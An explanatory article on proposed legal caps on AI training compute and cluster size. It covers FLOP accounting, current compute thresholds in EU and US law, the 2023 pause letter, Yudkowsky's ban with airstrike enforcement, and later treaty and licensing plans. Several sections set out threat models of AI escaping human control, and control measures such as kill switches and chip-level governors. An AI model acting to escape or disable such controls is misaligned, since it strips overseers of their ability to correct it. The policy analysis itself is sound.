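# Hard caps on AI training clusters and on the compute of a single training run

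## What a cap on training compute or cluster size would limit

A hard cap on AI training compute is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Proposals call for either a run cap, which limits the total computation in a single training run, or a cluster cap, which limits the speed of a single cluster or the number of chips in it. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have argued for caps since 2023, mostly because they fear that developers will build AI systems that nobody can control. Under the main compute thresholds already in law, a developer who crosses a threshold may continue training but takes on duties, such as reporting to a government.

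The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the FLOP of a run to the distance a car has driven, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute, as from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Because labs use many kinds of chip, hardware capacity is usually compared in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

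### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, the developer's software works through an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, because both help to predict text.

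Post-training trains a pre-trained model further. The developer may fine-tune it on examples of a particular task, or apply reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the software reinforces whatever led to high-scoring attempts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such enhancements as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, which was a fair description for the models of a few years ago. Labs have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so it now matters a good deal whether a legal definition of training includes it.

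Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. One request uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service handles so many requests that their total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article. Inference compute does not count toward a cap on a single training run, except where a developer uses it to produce training data.

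Developers keep enlarging their training runs because larger runs have given better models. Researchers call the regularity a scaling law, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites two of the studies behind it, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their compute.) Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a model's prediction error, its loss, with this formula:

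loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, since text is never wholly predictable. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are both around 0.3. Compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so each tenfold increase in compute lets a developer raise both P and D by a factor of about 3.2, which cuts the terms containing A and B by roughly 30%. A cap on a run's compute limits P × D, and therefore sets the lowest loss that a given training method can reach.

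Practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute than loss does. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, and there are wider doubts about compute as a measure of danger. Still, the returns on compute were good enough that developers increased the training compute of leading models four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

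### Two ways to count the FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both of the standard methods for estimating a run. One works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on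 any given token, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active parameters.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model with one trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, by the first formula.

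Developers can estimate a run's compute closely because they know their own token counts and chip-hours, but outsiders often cannot. Epoch AI treats its most confident estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones, including its estimate for GPT-4, to within a factor of about 31. The Commission accepts a 30% error from developers. That does little harm when crossing a threshold only triggers a notification, but under a ban someone would have to decide whether a run estimated at 10% below the ceiling was legal.

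Both formulas also leave open which compute counts as part of the run. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples, keeps the best 10 and does not publish the data, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and testing do not count, nor does training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). Under a run cap, the parent model would also have to stay below the ceiling, so this last exclusion is less generous than it looks.

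### How a run cap and a cluster cap are linked

A training run's duration is its total compute divided by the cluster's working speed. The durations below assume H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
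| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

A cluster cap formally limits only how fast a developer can train, but in practice it also limits the size of a training run. A company limited by law to 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and long before then, newer chips and better training methods would have made the model not worth finishing. If no developer will wait longer than a year, a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents amounts to a run cap of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, even if the law doesn't include one.

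A run cap without a cluster cap doesn't limit how fast a developer can train. On a million chips, a developer could pass 10^25 FLOP within a working day, which gives an inspector very little time to notice. Inspectors need records of what the chips were doing to enforce a run cap, whereas counting the chips and looking at the network cables might be enough to enforce a cluster cap. But a cluster cap restricts every use of the chips, including climate simulation and serving a chatbot. Chatbots would probably suffer less than training, because each request can run on its own copy of the model and the copies can sit in separate clusters. Training is harder to split across clusters, and the usefulness of a cluster cap depends largely on how hard it is.

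### Why regulators count compute

Training compute is one of the few things about a model that anyone can know before the model exists. A large run costs so much that the developer has almost certainly calculated the compute in advance. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) assumed a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, at which the 90-day example above would cost about $390 million in chip time alone. Test scores are available only after training, when there is already a model to steal or misuse. A developer can also game a test without changing the model's abilities, whereas cutting the compute, as Heim points out, generally makes the model weaker. The expense of large runs also keeps universities and small companies out of scope without a special exemption.

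The other attraction of capping compute is that compute is physical. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide, and a government can withhold chips far more easily than algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes both points and adds that a small number of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that bound those companies would reach nearly every large cluster in the world.

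### Compute thresholds in existing law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold of the main laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold.

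These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Restricting market access is the closest any of these laws comes to a prohibition, but it applies to selling a model in Europe, and the developer may still train it.

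In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, or 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about training above the threshold, including training they had only planned, and share the results of safety tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says the order also required providers to report if they hosted clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The peak speed of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the cluster in the worked example, is 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, so these thresholds no longer have legal force.

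California then adopted the 10^26 figure in SB 53, which has been in effect since January 2026. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

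New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and, after an amendment, the same $500 million threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that date, through a portal that opened in November, and will have 72 hours to report an incident (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

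These instruments all leave it legal to train a model of any size, and most of the people who made the case for them did not have a ban in mind. Heim describes a compute threshold as a trigger for further evaluation, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it a "filter". A filter can be crude because a closer assessment follows it. In the EU, for instance, a provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can agree and lift the extra duties. A hard cap has no second stage unless its drafters add one. Without it, the cap would ban harmless models above the limit and still allow dangerous ones below it, so the exact number matters far more in a cap than in any of the current laws.

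## The first calls for a ceiling in 2023

The first widely noticed call for a limit on AI training came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months but gave no numerical limit. Within days Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for about twenty years, called for a legal ceiling on training compute, also without a figure. That autumn Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a draft treaty.

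### A pause relative to GPT-4

The signatories asked all AI labs to observe the pause publicly and verifiably. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs could keep GPT-4 in use and continue other AI research. During the six months, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which independent experts would audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

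The letter mentions compute but doesn't propose a cap on it. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models, and the signatories replied that the time had come. They also wanted governments to track large pools of computing capability. When people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers consider the total computation in a run a good proxy for a model's power. It said a pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, but didn't propose one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so nobody outside the company could have turned the letter's limit into an exact figure.

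In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training one within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). By its own account, then, the company most affected by the letter was roughly complying with it, though for its own reasons and with nobody checking. A six-month pause could fit within the ordinary gap between two of OpenAI's flagship models.

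Companies kept preparing for larger runs regardless. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that they had, if anything, sped up, making vast investments in training infrastructure. Max Tegmark, the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

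According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the letter had more effect on the public debate, where it made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. At the end of May, Altman and other lab leaders who had not signed the letter signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause. By September, the institute was concentrating on measures short of a ban. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it asked governments to register large accumulations of computing resources and to license the deployment of powerful systems. In October, President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

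### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he said a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that the dangerous moment comes when AI passes human intelligence, and that a lab might cross that line without noticing because nobody can calculate in advance when it will happen.

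Yudkowsky then argues that humanity would not survive the creation of superhuman AI. In his view, developers know how to make a model more capable but not how to make it care about people, and a superhuman system that doesn't care about people would use their atoms for something else. He grants that someone could in principle build superhuman AI safely, but says it would take precision, new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret.

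Yudkowsky argues that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that the first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone who might have learned from it. The field took more than sixty years to get to GPT-4, and he thinks that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time. He also doesn't expect the labs to stop by themselves. He writes that many of their researchers foresee a catastrophe but believe that others would carry on if they quit.

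He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs. Governments would shut down all large clusters and put a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, so the proposal is both a cluster cap and a run cap. Governments and militaries would get no exceptions. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

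The ceiling was to move downward over the years, to make up for more efficient training algorithms. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, then a limit that starts at L has to fall after t years to

L / g^t

just to keep the best permitted model where it was. In other words, the limit has to hold effective compute constant, not actual compute. Yudkowsky gave no values for L or g. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP and that g is 2. After ten years it stands at about 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100-equivalent at 40% utilisation can perform in less than ten months. Closing the large clusters would no longer be enough to enforce such a limit, which may help to explain why he also wanted governments to track every GPU sold.

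The article is best remembered for its proposals for enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war if that made large training runs less likely. Critics accused him of advocating violence, and some read him as proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

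He answered both charges within two days. He argued that all law rests on force and that an honest advocate of a treaty should admit what enforcing it may involve, but that the lawful use of force by states differs from what people ordinarily call violence. He said he had meant a conventional attack on the data centre, not a nuclear one, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He wanted the threat made public well in advance, since wars can start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

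The article came up at a White House press briefing within days. Reporter Peter Doocy read out the prediction that everyone on Earth will die and asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She laughed and remarked on the delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

The proposed ceiling on compute requires much weaker assumptions about the danger from AI than the proposed airstrikes do. A ceiling could be sensible even if the chance of catastrophe were only a few percent, because if nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is, it is prudent to stop well short of it. Airstrikes that risk a nuclear exchange make sense only if the danger from AI is both greater than the danger of nuclear war and close to certain. Yudkowsky believes that it is, but his article supports this mostly with analogies,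 such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. Someone who finds the analogies unconvincing can still support the ceiling while rejecting the airstrikes.

### The draft treaty and its two thresholds

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023). The current version names only Miotti, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) credits it to both. Miotti later co-wrote a plan with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the treaty's.

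Under Article II, each member state would prohibit soldiers and civilians from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above a cap called the "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. Between that cap and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, a developer could proceed after showing that it follows the appropriate regulations and safeguards. Miotti and Wasil list information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits as examples. Below 10^21 FLOP, the treaty sets no compute-based duties, though states could set stricter rules of their own.

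Both numbers are low, even for 2023. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a single one reaches 10^21 in the same time. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ceiling. Because the ban covers possession and use, and the draft treaty has no exemption for existing models, it would have outlawed GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute wanted only to halt the development of more powerful models.

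The Danger Threshold, at 10^21 FLOP, would have covered far more developers than the ban at 10^24. The European Commission's example of a model with only 3.8 billion parameters, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is at 75 times the threshold. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti argues that compute limits would leave the great majority of AI development unhindered. That is plausible for the ban, but almost every developer of a general-purpose language model would have needed an auditor under the Danger Threshold.

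In the same paper, Miotti justifies 10^24 by noting that it is "around the size of ChatGPT" and that most AI development needs far less compute. Miotti also cites GPT-4's scores in professional exams, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years, and an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. These observations support a low ceiling, but the paper does not calculate 10^24 from them, and they would support 10^23 about as well.

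The definition of FLOP in Article I would have caused trouble in practice. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers that are each 32 binary digits long. Labs do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because chips process these much faster. Read literally, the definition leaves out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, and the draft has no rule for converting between the two kinds of operation.

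The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because they expect dangerous AI to need less compute as algorithms improve. But the draft has no voting rule for these conferences and no schedule of reductions, so the cap would stay at 10^24 until the states agreed to change it. The states would also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would then be responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI safely.

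The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they take. In principle, this covers systems that better algorithms could produce with less compute than the cap allows. The ban would be much harder to apply than the cap, because an inspector would have to recognise human-level AI, which Miotti and Wasil define only as human-level performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks.

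The treaty's enforcement is mild compared with Yudkowsky's plan. States would report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of advanced chips, and would negotiate a protocol for outside inspections later. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by peaceful means. A state could withdraw with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could have started it without the United States or China. In *Taking control*, Miotti suggests putting pressure on countries that stay out through sanctions and export controls on chips. He hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The summit instead produced the Bletchley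 Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe AI but set no limit on compute.

### A named model or a number of FLOP

A limit of "nothing more powerful than GPT-4" has one advantage over a cap of 10^24 FLOP in that it limits what a model can do. A lab that surpassed GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute would have broken the letter's rule, but not a FLOP cap at GPT-4's level. Such a limit needs no yearly revision for algorithmic progress, and anyone who had used GPT-4 could understand it.

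The pause would have been hard to enforce. Regulators would have had to agree on tests for whether a model was "more powerful" than GPT-4, and on how to treat one that was better at mathematics but worse at translation. The tests could only be run after a model was trained, too late to prevent the training. The pause would also have fallen mostly on OpenAI, because very few labs in the spring of 2023 could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. OpenAI's rivals could have used the time to catch up, though the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that.

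Developers know a training run's compute in advance, so a FLOP limit can be applied without waiting for test results. The total also grows steadily during the run, so someone can step in as it nears the limit, whereas a rule about being more powerful than GPT-4 gives no such point for stepping in. Under Article IV of Miotti and Wasil's proposal, states would practise halting a training run before it crosses the Moratorium Threshold or immediately afterwards.

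A FLOP limit requires someone to write the rules for counting compute and to keep lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil refer only to the compute "required to develop" a system and don't say whether this includes compute spent on synthetic data, failed experiments or a parent model. Their ceiling would also have become less effective each year that the Geneva conference failed to agree on a lower one.

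### What the extra time was for

Many people who took the risks seriously still opposed a pause because they couldn't see how anyone would use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he still thinks a pause in 2023 would have had little use, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has defended many of those who warn about AI, also calls the letter a mistake in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Some also worried that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so labs might make a larger and less predictable jump when they resumed training.

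The institute conceded that the work would take longer than six months. It hoped for a break in the race so that the companies could coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It suspected that many of them wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. As a precedent, it cited the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference of 1975 prohibited some and designed rules for the rest.

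The biologists, however, knew roughly which precautions to take. The pause letter called for protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but Miotti admits that experts in 2023 did not know how to demonstrate that an advanced system was safe. Six months would hardly have changed that. The reply is stronger for institutional work, such as chip registers and reporting requirements, which doesn't depend on how capable current models are. But the US government introduced its first reporting requirements seven months after the letter without a pause, so a pause wasn't strictly necessary for those.

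Yudkowsky largely shared the critics' view of the six-month moratorium. He wrote that he would support one if there were a plan for survival that depended on it, but that no such plan existed. He proposed a moratorium with no end date instead. Miotti and Wasil also set no end date, but their ban would end once the agency had compelling evidence of safety, and they gave the agency the task of finding out how to control powerful AI.

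That research might need powerful models to study. If Amodei is right about how little the models of 2023 could teach, a ceiling below GPT-4's level would have delayed the work that was supposed to allow the ceiling to be lifted. In *Taking control*, Miotti avoids this problem by exempting a single international research consortium from the cap, arguing that a secure public body with no competitors would have no reason to rush. Yudkowsky's argument rules out that exemption. He thinks the danger comes from the system itself, so a careful owner would not reduce it without knowing how to control the system.

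## Two proposals for a cap at 10^27 FLOP

Two later plans set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, much higher than the draft treaty of 2023. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote that treaty, published *A Narrow Path* with several co-authors in 2024 and revised it in April 2025. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published his essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. Both plans limit total compute and speed, and both give developers duties that begin well below the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, lists the speed limits as 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre's plan and 10^19 FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's limit, however, applies to how fast a finished model may run, and restricts training clusters only indirectly.

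### Why Aguirre wants two limits

Aguirre wants to prevent both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, but with different tools. By AGI he means a system that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. A superintelligence would outdo human experts, or even whole human institutions, at nearly all intellectual work. The compute limits are meant to stop superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human with the detailed proposals, he concedes that a compute cap is a blunt tool, and that unless it is quite low it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on liability law and licensing to prevent such an AGI.

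In an earlier essay, *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023, revised September 2024) explains at more length why he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He argues that researchers have no method, even in theory, for making an advanced system reliably care about what people want. He also thinks that even an obedient system would slip out of human control because of its speed. He compares this to running a large company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive, who could still approve decisions but could no longer follow them. He adds that if one country did get a superintelligence it could control, its rivals would have every reason to steal or destroy it.

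A limit on training compute restricts how capable a single neural network can become, but not how many copies of it a company runs or how fast they run. Aguirre thinks that many expert-level systems, running in parallel at high speed and sharing what they learn, would probably amount to a superintelligence even if no single one did. He therefore proposes a second limit, on the rate of computation in a working system of connected models. He wants the most general parts of such a system to run at roughly human speed so that people can stay meaningfully involved.

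In the 2024 version of *Close the Gates*, the proposed limits suited this purpose fairly well. Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to keep up with human thought, which he put at about seven tokens a second. His example limits were 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running a model, so the speed limit was at the top of that range. In *Keep the Future Human* he raised the training limit tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed limit ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP/s. By his own earlier estimate, a system at the new speed limit could do as much thinking as 10,000 to 100,000 people, far more than the chief executive in his example could follow.

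The true number is probably much larger. Aguirre based his estimate on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, that would imply a model with 280 trillion active parameters, so the leaked figure is probably about a thousand times too high. A model with one trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at seven tokens a second. At 10^20 FLOP/s, about seven million such streams of thought could run at once. Chips usually run well below their peak speed when generating text, which lowers the number, but hardly to a level that people could supervise. The 2025 limit would stop a company from putting a million of today's chips to work on one problem, but it wouldn't keep AI at a human pace.

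### What counts towards Aguirre's limits

Aguirre counts compute more strictly than the European Commission does. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* he starts from a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed an output. A model's training compute includes data preparation and fine-tuning. For a distilled model, it also includes the training of the larger parent model, which the Commission leaves out. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on a parent and 3 × 10^26 on a smaller model that learns from it. Each run is below the cap, but the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so it would be illegal. Failed trials don't count, as long as a human decided to discard them.

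The main text of the essay goes further and limits the total compute behind any *output* of a model to 10^27 FLOP. This total includes the compute used to train and run the model, and to produce any earlier AI outputs that the model used as input, back to the last point where a human made a significant change. An AI agent that works for months on its own results would gradually approach the cap. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would reach the cap in about 116 days even if its training had used no compute. If its training had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach the cap in about 58 days.

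Read that way, the rule would force a human to step in from time to time, which is close to what Aguirre wanted from a speed limit. But "significant" is vague, and a company might have an employee edit a paragraph every few weeks and call the change significant. Aguirre is also inconsistent. The table of risk tiers in the appendixes applies the 10^27 limit only to training, so a legislator would have to pick one version.

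Aguirre's speed limit applies to how quickly the compute behind a series of outputs grows from one output to the next. Two customers' conversations with a chatbot don't affect each other, so each would count separately, and a popular service could run on any number of chips. In practice, though, he suggests approximating the rate by the speed of the whole cluster. By that measure, a chatbot on a cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would break the limit even if no conversation used more than a few chips.

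Neither version mentions training clusters. Read literally, both would let a developer train on a million chips and reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, so long as the finished model ran below the speed limit. To enforce that limit, Aguirre suggests building chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list or, in *Close the Gates*, limiting how many GPUs can communicate at high bandwidth. Training depends on the same connections, so in practice either method would also cap training clusters, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

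### Liability and licensing below the cap

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require developers to report their compute totals to a regulator if they exceed 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP/s for running a model. Developers would at first submit good-faith estimates every quarter, and later provide cryptographic proof. Any closely networked cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would also need regular permission to keep computing. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would grant this permission and could switch off a model by withholding it.

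The licensing tiers depend mostly on how many of the three AGI properties a system has in a strong form, and only slightly on compute. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong only in intelligence. Developers could train such systems without approval, though they might need it for some uses. For a system with two strong properties, the developer would have to register the training and pass independent safety audits before deployment. For a system with all three, the developer would need a national authority's approval before training. Before deployment, the developer would also have to guarantee, among other things, that people could control the system and that nobody could remove its kill switch. The top tier is for models that exceed 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s, which Aguirre would ban until an international agreement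 raised the cap.

Because licensing agencies take years to build, Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law first. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Under his rules, anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm it did even if nobody could prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies involved. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in some cases.

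Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that it uses little enough compute. Aguirre sets the compute limit for this exemption at least ten times below the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, and requires only credible estimates as proof. Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a developer could still train legally but would have to show one of the other properties to avoid strict liability.

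Aguirre hopes that companies will then decide not to build AGI until they can control it. That might work for accidents that a company could survive and whose damages a court could calculate. It would work less well against the disasters that worry him most, since nobody would be left to sue after a global loss of control. An executive who doesn't believe in the danger also has little reason to fear the penalty. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm and wants regulation to take over. The cap covers the period before regulation is ready, but only for models above 10^27 FLOP.

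### Three licences and four prohibitions

Miotti and his co-authors give governments a larger role in *A Narrow Path*, which has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they build international institutions strong enough to withstand rivalry between states. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Aguirre endorses the plan, but in *Keep the Future Human* he describes it as more centralised than his own, since it would send all frontier development through a single international body, and he thinks it would take even more political will.

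ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from Miotti's campaign group, describes the national part of the scheme. Governments would turn their existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- A *training licence*, for anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants must show how they would reduce the risks and how they would shut the system down if the risks became unacceptable.
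- A *compute licence*, for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100-equivalents. Licensees must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An *application licence*, for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

An AI Safety Board inside the regulator would set the thresholds, with advice from a group of scientists, and could order a company to shut down a model. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same two numerical thresholds for *A Narrow Path*, plus higher absolute limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. The brief has no absolute limit on compute. If a government adopted only the brief, a licensed developer could train a model of any size the regulator approved, and the scheme would no longer be a hard cap.

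ControlAI would also prohibit four kinds of AI at any level of compute: superintelligent systems, systems for which there is no robust argument that they won't use dangerous capabilities, systems that can break out of their designated environment, and systems that improve or develop other AI systems. A regulator could revoke an offender's licence, delete its models and pursue criminal charges.

The prohibition on AI that improves AI caused the most argument when the authors announced *A Narrow Path* online. One commenter thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software written by humans. The commenter pointed out that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today, since developers find a model's weights by optimisation.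 The objection seems right on a careful reading of the definition. Using AI to improve AI was also already common, and Aguirre had noted by 2024 that AI was helping programmers write code for AI development.

 The prohibition would therefore reach well into ordinary work at the labs.

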